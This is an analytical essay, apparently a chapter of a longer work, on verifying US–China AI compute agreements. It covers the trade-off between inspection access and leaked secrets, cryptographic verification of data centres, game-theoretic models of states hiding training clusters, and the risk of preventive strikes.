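In the models so far, the risk of a false alarm is the only harm that inspection can do to the inspected state. But an inspector who enters a data centre to count its chips also sees how it gets its power, who guards it and perhaps which government agencies use it. Before signing, a government has to consider what a hostile rival could do with that knowledge.

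Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this danger is the main obstacle to arms control. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other would cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can end the secrecy by letting its rival inspect.

### Too little access or too much

In their model, one state might arm and its rival might monitor it. The argument runs as follows:

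1. Without a deal, the first state tries to arm, and its rival puts up with this, arms in response or attacks. All of this is costly, so a deal could leave both better off.
2. The rival can offer concessions in return for restraint and withdraw them if it detects cheating. That works only if detection is likely enough, which sets a minimum level of monitoring. The minimum is higher for weapons that a state can build quickly or that would greatly change the balance of power.
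3. If the rival's satellites and spies reach the minimum, the two sides can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise the first state has to open up.
4. Access also reveals other things, such as the weak points of a military base. Beyond some level of openness, the rival would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. This sets a maximum.
5. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible.

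An agreement with too much access therefore fails because the inspector can't be trusted, even if the inspected state would have complied.

If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of monitoring would support a deal, however tempting cheating was. Under perfect monitoring, the rival would learn of a violation immediately and could respond as effectively as it would have without a deal. Until a violation occurred, both sides would save the cost of arming.

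### The trade-off as a formula

Let *S*(*p*) be the security a state loses by accepting inspections that achieve detection probability *p*, and let *B* be its benefit from mutual restraint. A deal needs the loss at the deterrence threshold to be smaller than the benefit:

*S*(*G*/(*G* + *P*)) < *B*

In a mutual agreement, this condition has to hold for both states. It simplifies Coe and Vaynman's model, where the maximum also depends on what the inspector would gain by exploiting its access and what the inspected state would gain by shutting the inspectors out and arming.

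In the running example, the threshold is 60%. If the rival already has a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster through its own intelligence, inspections have to supply the other 30 percentage points. Suppose *B* is 5 for two states that differ only in where they keep their AI chips. One keeps them in commercial data centres, the other on military bases, where inspectors would see much more.

| | Commercial sites | Military sites |
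|---|---|---|
| Security loss per 10 points of extra detection | 1 | 2.5 |
| Loss at the 60% threshold | 3 | 7.5 |
| Detection probability at which the loss equals *B* | 80% | 50% |
| Is a deal possible? | Yes, between 60% and 80% | No |

The second state would refuse the deal even if it had no intention of cheating. It would accept if the rival's own intelligence gave more than a 40% chance of detection, or if inspectors could learn the same amount while exposing a third fewer secrets. A penalty above 6 would also be enough, because it would bring the threshold below 50%. Credible penalties can therefore replace some access. A larger gain from cheating makes a deal harder to reach, and a gain above 16 would rule one out even with the first state.

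Intrusive inspections can also weaken deterrence directly. When the penalty for cheating is losing the agreement, a state loses only what the agreement is worth to it minus *S*. In the earlier example of a patient state, the agreement's future was worth 9 and the threshold was 40%. If inspections reduce that value by 3, the state has only 6 to lose, and the threshold rises to 50%.

### Inspections that states refused or accepted

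Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office, which concealed weapons programmes but also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

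Treating a refused inspection as a sign of a serious violation could mislead the parties to a compute treaty, because innocent states may also refuse, to protect other secrets. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a state has a hidden cluster, and that a state with one refuses entry 90% of the time. If innocent states refuse 30% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of a hidden cluster only to 14%. If they refuse 1% of the time, it raises the chance to 83%. A refusal is therefore much stronger evidence when inspections are designed so that innocent states can safely accept them.

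Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. But a factory that made commercial planes could soon switch to bombers. Inspections could have policed limits on aircraft, as they had in Germany after 1918, but the British Admiralty feared that they would reveal how much Britain's stocks of war material had shrunk. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. A state may therefore want to hide its weakness from allies as well as enemies.

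Satellites made some Cold War agreements possible without inspectors. Talks on freezing strategic forces failed in 1964, but similar talks led to the SALT I agreement of 1972 after satellite surveillance improved. Treaties can protect this kind of monitoring. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari use a database of 33 agreements and find ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and similar national means of monitoring, and seven that forbid concealment, all in bilateral treaties. Such clauses raise the chance of detection without requiring a state to let inspectors into its buildings.

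The INF Treaty covered missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. In the second round, it asked for access to only one missile factory and devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

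The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides judged the remaining risk acceptable. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals objected to inspections mainly because inspections would expose waste and incompetence. *S* is therefore an estimate, and it may come from officials whom inspections would embarrass.

Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this figure doesn't show how much of that spending a better inspection scheme would have prevented. The contrast between the two rounds of INF talks is stronger evidence, because the weapons stayed the same while the inspection procedure changed. But Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the rounds, and his wish for better relations may explain part of the result.

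### Between a silo and a fermenter

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) identifies two properties that affect how hard a technology is to control. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely and deeply armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access to reach a given chance of detection when distinguishability is low, and they will see more unrelated secrets in the process if integration is high.

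| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| Missile in a silo | High | Low |
| AI cluster | High for the building, low for the work inside | High |
| Biotechnology | Low | High |

These properties explain why Daley places AI clusters between missile silos and fermenters. He lists what a monitor might want to know about a declared training run, including how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what the workload is. A rival could learn from the answers how quickly the state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

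To find a hidden cluster, inspectors need to learn only whether a building contains undeclared AI chips. But a government is likely to put such a cluster at a site it already has good reasons to close to foreigners.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley accepts that new technology should ease the problem by letting inspectors learn more from less access, but argues that the same tools also extract more secrets. A series of reports about chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages might show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could combine these reports with satellite images, hiring records and publications. It could also store the reports and reanalyse them years later with better AI.

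Daley calls the result a feedback loop. A state that fears such inferences restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival less certain that the state is complying. The rival improves its analysis to make up for the missing data, which makes the inspected state more fearful. The rival also asks for more access, and opponents of the agreement at home can use the remaining doubt to demand still more.

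Whether better monitoring helps depends on whether its ability to detect cheating or its ability to extract secrets improves faster. In the example of the state with commercial data centres, inspections caused a loss of 3 and restraint was worth 5. Suppose new software needs only two-thirds as much data for the same chance of detection but extracts twice as many secrets from each piece. The loss rises to 4, and a deal is still possible. If the software extracts three times as many secrets, the loss is 6 and the deal fails. Daley's argument is therefore a good reason to test what a monitoring system leaks as carefully as what it detects, but it doesn't show that better monitoring usually makes agreement harder.

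Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means separating evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. He considers it still conjecture that this could work for large clusters against a hostile government.

### Proving compliance without showing the data

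The INF missile sensor was an early form of managed access, because it revealed one fact and concealed the rest. Cryptography could do something similar for computation. As Lawfare explains, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and show the result to another party, who can confirm that the right program and data were used without seeing the data.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, describes how this might work in a declared data centre:

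1. Network taps copy the data passing between the servers, and the operator stores this record on site.
2. The taps send the inspector only a signed hash of each piece of data. A hash is a short number that works like a fingerprint: changing the data changes the number, but nobody can practically work backwards from the number to the data.
3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator has to put the matching records into a sealed computer system with no outside connection, which checks that they fit the hashes.
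4. The sealed system repeats the recorded computation to confirm that it was what the operator claimed. It then gives the inspector an answer in a form agreed beforehand, such as whether the work was permitted.

The inspector needs only a small sample because the operator can't predict which records the inspector will choose. If 1% of the recorded work were forbidden training, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including some of it.

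Neither government would trust a chip made by the other, so Cankaya has each side run the critical calculations on its own hardware and compare the results. The operator also receives a copy of everything a tap sends out and can check it for stolen data. The design also needs physical security, including controls on who enters the building and sensors that detect hidden radio or sound signals.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 H100s at the 2025 price, 1% would be about $31 million. Coe and Vaynman likewise regard the monitoring budget as negligible in most cases compared with the cost of an arms race.

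Some secrets would still leak. The rival would know where the data centre was and something about its layout, and even a stream of hashes could show when the servers were busy unless the taps sent them at a constant rate. The system would also produce false alarms, for instance when a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory. Cankaya expects it to check millions of workloads a day, so an error rate of one in a million would mean at least one false alarm every day. The two sides would have to agree on a procedure for finding the cause, and each stage of the investigation would require the operator to reveal more.

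### How ready the technology is

Cankaya's design is meant to be installed in weeks or months, so it uses parts that manufacturers already make. But it is still a proposal, and Cankaya asks experts in security and diplomacy to point out mistakes in the draft. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* estimated in 2025 that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

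The simplest version would allow only inference, which means running a finished model, and forbid all training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three measures, at least one of which would be needed for confidence that inference checks would slow training substantially:

- Tests that account for more than 95% of the chips' computation, which leave little capacity for secret work.
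- Wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a secret training run keeps losing its progress.
- Repeating the computation behind a model's outputs so accurately that less than 0.01% of their capacity could carry hidden data.

The analysis knows of no prototype that reaches any of these levels.

A ban on all training is easier to verify than a partial ban, but states give up more under it. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against concentrating on verifying a full ban, because checks on training, though arguably harder to build, would let some training continue. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar choice in the 1930s, when the powers could have made armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, at an absurd cost to their economies. In the formula, a broader ban reduces the inspection loss *S* but may also reduce *B*.

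### Sites without network taps

Like any sensor at a declared site, Cankaya's taps can't detect a hidden cluster, but they could help indirectly by reducing the security loss from checks at declared sites. Suppose a state will accept a total security loss of 5. If checks at declared sites cause a loss of 3, searches elsewhere can cause a loss of at most 2. Reducing the loss from the checks to 1 would raise that limit to 4.

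Managed access could make those searches less revealing. Before a visit, the inspected state could cover its screens and remove documents, and inspectors could look only for AI chips. They would still learn about the building's layout and guards. A rival could use that information to sabotage or bomb the building, so an agreement that relies on the threat of such attacks gives states another reason to refuse inspection.

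An international inspectorate could reduce this danger by telling the rival only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the trade-off altogether if both sides trusted the inspectorate. They might not trust it, given that inspection teams in Iraq were infiltrated.

### Accepting the leak

The guest article *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that the search for perfect privacy is unnecessary. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and could read internal messages, code and records of computer use. Chip records would deal with hidden projects.

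They argue that this would expose few secrets that spies can't already get. Staff often change jobs, companies share discoveries widely on internal channels, and governments can bribe employees or break into networks. On this view, *S* should include only what a rival would learn beyond what it can already steal. That is correct, and it may make the loss much smaller for commercial research. The argument is less persuasive for military and intelligence work, which governments protect far better.

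Whole-lab inspection could also increase the temptation to cheat. If inspectors took home their rival's best training methods, a hidden project could use them, which would raise *G* and with it the deterrence threshold. The authors point to the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases, but inspectors don't learn how to build better warheads by counting them.

### What Washington and Beijing might accept

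Each government has to worry about both sides of the trade-off. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes US Vice President JD Vance as saying he did not know whether to support a pause in dangerous AI development, partly because China might not pause too. That concern calls for transparency. But Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the United States has also accused China of stealing AI technology, which makes it harder to imagine Chinese inspectors in American laboratories.

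On the Chinese side, Dong favours records that outsiders can check. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong notes that cryptography can prove that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data. This is one scholar's view, but it is close to what Cankaya's system is meant to provide.

China also has some experience of foreign inspectors. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that the IAEA carries out treaty-based inspections there alongside Chinese regulators, and suggests this as a precedent for AI. The precedent fits declared data centres better than hidden ones, because the IAEA has no right to search for undeclared civil nuclear sites in China or the United States. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, they each choose which civil sites to open to it.

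In November 2026, a group of Chinese and Western researchers discussed three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They don't claim that both governments would accept any particular arrangement. They write that finding one both would accept will take more research, testing, and discussions with officials and companies. They also want the two countries to develop verification methods in a way that both can trust.

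Joint development could show each government what a system detects and what it leaks before either has to rely on it. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That work took two decades. He argues an AI version would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises or separate tests in each country.

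## When each state suspects the other

In an agreement between the United States and China, each government would inspect the other while deciding whether to comply itself. Either might build a hidden cluster to gain a secret lead over an honest rival, or as insurance because it feared the rival already had one. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, call these motives greed and fear, following Thomas Hobbes's account of why people fight. Only the threat of exposure would restrain a greedy government, but a fearful one would also stop if it became confident that its rival was honest.

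### Cheating as insurance

The running example gave *G* the same value whatever the rival did. Suppose instead that *G* is 2 if the rival complies and 8 if it cheats. The second figure is larger because a state that complied while its rival cheated would fall behind, and a cluster of its own would prevent that. With a penalty of 4 and a detection probability of 50%, cheating is worth

- 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −1 against a rival that complies, and
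- 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 4 = 2 against a rival that cheats.

If the state thinks the rival is cheating with probability *r*, cheating is worth −(1 − *r*) + 2*r*, or 3*r* − 1. The state therefore gains from cheating when *r* exceeds one third.

These figures compare cheating with complying, so they leave out the harm that the rival's cluster does. Suppose this harm costs a complying state 6 on average. The state's payoffs are then:

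| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **State complies** | 0 | −6 |
| **State cheats** | −1 | −4 |

If both states comply, neither gains by switching alone, because 0 is better than −1. The same is true if both cheat, because −4 is better than −6. Mutual honesty and mutual cheating are therefore both equilibria, although both states prefer mutual honesty. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, mutual racing likewise remains an equilibrium even when the two countries could sustain a pause.

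The penalty for cheating may also be smaller when the rival is cheating too, since a state loses little from the end of an agreement that the other side is already breaking. If *P* falls to 2 in that case, cheating becomes the better choice once a state sees more than a one-in-four chance that its rival is cheating.

Domestic politics can add to the fear. In one version of Baliga and Sjöström's model, leaders lose office only if they stay peaceful while the other side is aggressive, and these leaders are more aggressive than dictators. An American official would be in a similar position if they could keep their job after the exposure of a hidden American cluster, but not after the news that only China had built one.

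### How inspections change beliefs

With these gains, the amount of suspicion a state can tolerate depends heavily on the detection probability.

| Detection probability | Suspicion above which cheating pays |
|---|---|
| Below 33% | None needed |
| 40% | 11% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 67% |
| Above 67% | Cheating never pays |

When the detection probability is between 33% and 67%, the outcome depends on what the two governments believe, which inspections can also influence. Suppose the detection probability is 50% and Washington sees a 40% chance that Beijing has a hidden cluster, which is enough to make cheating the better choice for Washington. Inspectors then search for the cluster, with the same 50% detection probability and a 10% false alarm rate, and find nothing. The chance of a hidden cluster falls to 27%, so Washington now does better by complying, even though the penalty and its own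 risk of exposure haven't changed.

A false alarm has the opposite effect. If Washington had started with a suspicion of only 20%, an alarm would raise it to 56%, and a mistaken accusation could lead the accused state to start cheating. Confidential follow-up is therefore more valuable between two suspicious states than in the one-sided game.

Both sides also need to know about the reassurance. If an American spy reports that China is honest, Washington relaxes, but Beijing doesn't know Washington has been reassured and may still expect it to cheat. A finding is therefore more useful when inspectors deliver it to both governments than when only one government has it.

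Inspectors who cannot rule out a hidden cluster can still help by setting a reliable upper limit on its possible size. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a developer that rushes to deploy advanced AI partly because it doesn't know how close its rival is. If monitoring shows that the rival is far behind, the leader can wait and put safety first. In a compute agreement, an upper limit on hidden clusters would give a state similar reassurance. If that limit cut the gain from insurance from 8 to 5, the state could tolerate a suspicion of 67% instead of 33%.

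*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification makes an agreement more stable by reducing what a state gains from breaking it first. A state can still break the agreement suddenly, but verification makes it harder to build a large lead before the other side reacts.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The debate about AI often mixes up two situations from game theory, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will stay, but gets nothing if the other leaves.

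The example above is a stag hunt. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the gain against an honest rival rises from 2 to 6, because cheating is then worth 1 even against a rival that complies. Reassurance no longer helps, but better detection does. At a detection probability of 65%, cheating is worth −0.5 against an honest rival and 0.2 against one that cheats, so the game is a stag hunt again. Above 67%, complying is better whatever the rival does. The inspections two states agree to therefore partly determine which game they play.

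Published models disagree mainly because they assume different payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security by its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and assumes that work on safety slows capability growth. Under these assumptions, a state that pauses alone always loses security. The measure leaves out the danger of losing control of AI, because the paper treats it as a more distant threat than defeat by a rival.

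Katzke and Futerman put that danger into the payoffs and get a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. They conclude that a state would break an agreement only if it believed another state was doing so, and that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. These conclusions follow if governments fear superintelligence as much as Katzke and Futerman think they should, but not if a leader expects to control it.

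Both games appear in the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). Two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the prize, how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the technology is.

| Outcome | What the states do | When it happens |
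|---|---|---|
| Harmony | Both pause | Both see catastrophe as far worse than losing the race |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each wants to pause only if the other does |
| Preemption | Both race | Fear of the rival winning outweighs fear of catastrophe |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other races | The state behind sees a chance to overtake |

Subversion matters most for hidden clusters, because both states would have the same inspection rights even though one would be more tempted to cheat. Inspectors might need to search harder in the country that is behind in AI, which would probably resent it.

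In the model, preemption is also most likely when the two states are nearly level. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that near parity is the best time for a truce. They imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish may want to run, but two runners on the starting line should agree to cancel the race.

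The two arguments are compatible, since parity can make an agreement both more valuable and more tempting to cheat on. Goldstein and Salib accept that each side would worry about the other racing in secret. They also suggest that a small lead may be worth little when rivals are level, which would reduce the temptation to cheat. But in the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower with as much compute as the paused leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

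### The RAND model

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), gives the clearest published account of when one game turns into the other. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In the report's model, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI first.

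The country that comes first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country also lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*, which here stands for the shared danger of catastrophe.

Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

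(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game of the stag hunt type if the left side is smaller. For illustration, let *A* be 100, *B* be 40 and *x* be 30%. The left side is then 0.2 × 60 = 12.

| A country's average payoff | Shared danger of 10 | Shared danger of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay cautious | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | 72 | 67 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 48 | 43 |
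| Both accelerate | 60 | 55 |

In both columns, a country should accelerate if it expects its rival to, because it will suffer the shared danger anyway. If it expects its rival to be cautious, it still accelerates in the first column but prefers caution in the second.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, with smaller returns from AI along the way. Cooperation is easier if those returns favour caution and if AGI seems far off. It is easier still if each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. Suppose the danger is 10, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in each round and the interim returns are always equal. A country that accelerates first gains 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average. But there is an 80% chance that AGI has not arrived by the next round. Both countries then accelerate for good, and the country that moved first loses 10.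 Its expected loss is 8, far more than the gain.

This threat works only if the other country notices the acceleration. If nobody noticed, the first country could keep accelerating and gain 2 overall. A country that hides a cluster is trying to do this. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs ways to share information and verify commitments, even when both countries want to cooperate.

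The report also lists its model's limits. The model assumes that both countries know all the payoffs and judge the risks identically, so neither can be unsure whether its rival is greedy. It also assumes that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. The report doesn't estimate *A*, *B* or *c*, so it can't show which game the United States and China are playing.

In the model, somebody always develops AGI, so it fits an agreement to slow AI development better than one to stop it. A hidden cluster is also much smaller than a national decision to accelerate. If the cluster raised a state's chance of being first only from 50% to 53%, the temptation would fall from 12 to 1.8. But the cluster might add little danger too, and if it added less than 1.8, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

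### A few determined cheats

Even in a stag hunt, where both states do best by cooperating, uncertainty about the rival's motives can prevent cooperation. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show that a very small chance of facing a determined aggressor can make an arms race inevitable, even though both governments almost certainly want to avoid one.

Their later model shows this with illustrative numbers. Suppose a government's cost of cheating is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and only that government knows it. A government gains 1 if it cheats while its rival complies, and loses 11 if it complies while its rival cheats.

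1. Governments with costs below 1, or 10% of the total, cheat whatever they expect.
2. Because of that 10% risk, governments with costs up to 2 cheat in self-defence, which makes 20%.
3. Because of that 20% risk, governments with costs up to 3 cheat too.

The process continues until every government cheats. If a government lost only 8 by complying while the other cheated, the process would stop when a third of governments were cheating.

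Expected penalties make cheating less attractive. If inspections created an expected penalty slightly above 1 for every government, nobody would cheat an honest rival and the spiral would never start. An expected penalty of only 0.5 would halve the share of determined cheats to 5%, but the spiral would still reach everyone. Deterring the few greediest governments can therefore keep many others from cheating too. This result should apply well to compute agreements, since it requires only that each side be unsure of the other's motives and much more afraid of falling behind than eager to get ahead.

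Talking can also stop the spiral if determined aggressors are rare, though it is useless in a prisoner's dilemma. In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, moderately tough governments admit that they are tough, because they most want to know what the other side will do. The most peaceful and the most aggressive governments both send friendly messages. Because the moderately tough governments have identified themselves, the peaceful ones can risk trusting a friendly message.

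An aggressor can still use friendly messages as cover. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British one, with no intention of respecting the treaty. Signing a compute agreement would likewise not show whether a government wanted restraint or was planning a hidden cluster. The talks Washington and Beijing have agreed to hold could reduce each side's fear of the other, but only inspections could expose a government that wanted to cheat for advantage.

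### Striking on suspicion

A state that suspects another of hiding a cluster could attack or sabotage it before inspectors confirm that it exists. Research on nuclear programmes shows how this can happen even when both governments would prefer peace.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) compares weapons programmes that a rival can see with programmes it can't. If the rival sees everything, the threat of a preventive war deters the programme and peace lasts. If a programme can stay hidden, a state may try to finish a weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence.

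Suppose the rival would lose 20 if a hidden project succeeded. A strike would certainly stop the project, but the rival would lose 5 by striking, whether or not the project existed. It therefore gains by striking once it thinks the chance of a hidden project is above 25%. If the strike could start a nuclear war and the loss were 100, no amount of suspicion would justify it. If the rival could use covert sabotage instead and lose only 2, any suspicion above 10% would be enough.

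Debs and Monteiro's result therefore applies better to sabotage between the United States and China than to open war. A suspicious government would also need to know where the cluster was. Otherwise, it might sabotage declared data centres or chip factories instead, and harm a state that was complying.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) adds timing. In its model, a state watches a rival's nuclear programme through imperfect intelligence and waits to attack until success seems imminent. Sometimes it waits too long and is surprised by the weapon, or attacks a programme that was not close to success. Better monitoring can encourage states to start programmes, possibly because a well-informed rival can wait longer before attacking, which makes the early stages safer.

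Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports the conclusion that governments should judge each measure by its effect on each potential proliferator, because one that discourages some may encourage others.

The risk of mistakes also applies to AI, but waiting until the last moment would be much harder. A training run may last only days, and a rival may not know how capable the model will be until the run is over. The perverse effect of monitoring also matters less if the agreement penalises the first diversion of chips, because a state can then no longer go through the early stages safely.

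In separate work on non-proliferation deals, Bas and Coe find that states can reach a deal more easily when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success than at stages in between. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal. A country behind in AI might hold out for better terms in the same way. Waiting would be especially dangerous with AI, because the last stage before superintelligence may be too short for negotiations.

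Doubt about a state's weapons can sometimes keep the peace. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a great power that may attack a small country that might have advanced weapons. If the small country can keep its rival uncertain, it deters some attacks and has less need to arm. Inspections remove that protection and can push the small country to build the weapons. Saddam Hussein refused to dispel doubts about his weapons because he thought the truth would embolden his enemies.

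This result mostly does not apply to the United States and China. Their nuclear forces deter an attack whether or not they have hidden clusters, and AI chips offer no protection until they produce something useful. The result could matter for a smaller country without nuclear weapons.

Accepting inspections does not guarantee safety from attack either. The introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than ten strikes on nuclear programmes and describes many of the targets as officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards. A compute agreement could therefore include a promise not to attack declared sites, which would give states another reason to declare them.

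### Companies that act alone

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments control their companies' choices. But a company could hide a cluster from its own government, as smugglers already hide chip sales from theirs. Suppose a country has 20 companies able to do this, and each has an independent 1% chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is 18%. If the government has a 5% chance of running a secret project, only about one hidden cluster in five would belong to the government.

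A rival that found a violation could not easily tell whether the government or a company was responsible. If the rival always punished the government, innocent governments would suffer for their companies' violations, which would weaken deterrence just as false alarms do. But if it never punished the government, a government could run its project through a company and deny all knowledge of it.

The agreement could avoid both problems by judging the government on what it does next. It could require the government to close the cluster by a deadline, hand over the records and prosecute those responsible. An innocent government would lose little by complying, while a guilty one would lose its project and might have to prosecute people who could reveal its role.

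Governments also have more power over companies than over each other. They can search offices, audit accounts and imprison directors, so the penalty is far easier to enforce. The whole-lab inspectors that AI Frontiers proposes could also question employees, which would help expose unapproved training in known laboratories. But a secret subsidiary with its own building would be as hard to find as a government's cluster.

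### Countries that host the chips

A state could also put its hidden cluster in a third country that had not signed the agreement. The same formula applies to the host. If hosting would earn it 1 in rent and favours, but detection would lose it 9 because the signatories would cut off its supply of chips, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter it. The threat of a cutoff is more believable than it would be against China, because few countries can make advanced chips themselves.

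Reaching even 10% is difficult where inspectors have no right of entry. The signatories could solve this by selling chips only to countries that accept the register and inspections. Host countries would also need to know who was renting their computers and for what, since a customer can use them from anywhere. Hosts without nuclear weapons have their own reason to cooperate, because a threat to attack a suspected cluster is more believable against them.

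Third parties could also stir up suspicion deliberately. Baliga and Sjöström show in *The Hobbesian Trap* that a provocateur can push two otherwise peaceful governments into conflict by exploiting their fear of each other. Under a compute agreement, a forged shipping record might be enough to do this, so inspectors should check where a tip came from before either government acts on it.

Suspicion also adds up as more countries become able to build a dangerous cluster. Roussel and colleagues justify a two-player model on the grounds that few countries have the necessary computing power and talent. Suppose instead that a state had four capable rivals, thought each had an independent 10% chance of cheating, and feared one hidden cluster as much as several. The chance that at least one was cheating would be 34%, just above the level at which insurance is worthwhile in the example, even though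 the state thought each rival was probably honest.

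## How much verification is enough to deter

The deterrence threshold, *G*/(*G*+*P*), rises as the gain grows relative to the penalty. The table shows what inspectors must achieve as the threshold rises. The last column uses the constant-rate timing model for a 12-month project.

| Gain ÷ penalty | Detection needed | Violations that may escape | Longest mean time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 91% | 126 months |
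| 1 | 50% | 50% | 17 months |
| 9 | 90% | 10% | 5.2 months |
| 99 | 99% | 1% | 2.6 months |

The running example, with a ratio of 1.5, falls just below the second row. A government that expects a decisive lead belongs much further down. A 90% detection probability, which the IAEA calls high, would only just deter a state in the third row.

To raise detection from 90% to 99%, inspectors would have to cut the share of violations they miss to a tenth. If each layer of verification independently caught half of all violations, one layer would be just enough for the second row, but the third row would need four and the last row seven. Real layers also share blind spots. If one hidden project in twenty could evade every layer, overall detection could never exceed 95%.

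False alarms also limit how high inspectors can push the detection rate. In the earlier chip count, catching 90% of diversions meant wrongly accusing 20% of complying states. To catch 99%, inspectors would have to raise an alarm unless the count found at least 470 more chips than declared, and they would then wrongly accuse 58% of complying states.

A government that thinks a lead would be decisive is therefore hard to deter with verification alone. Making the gain from cheating ten times smaller, or the penalty ten times larger, moves a state up by about one row in the table.

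### The cheat chooses the size

A government planning a hidden cluster also decides how large to make it. A larger cluster could give it a bigger lead but is easier to find.

*How to Catch a GPU* describes how clusters become harder to spot from the outside as they shrink. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs an array of cooling towers, which looks out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A facility with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. A program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it.

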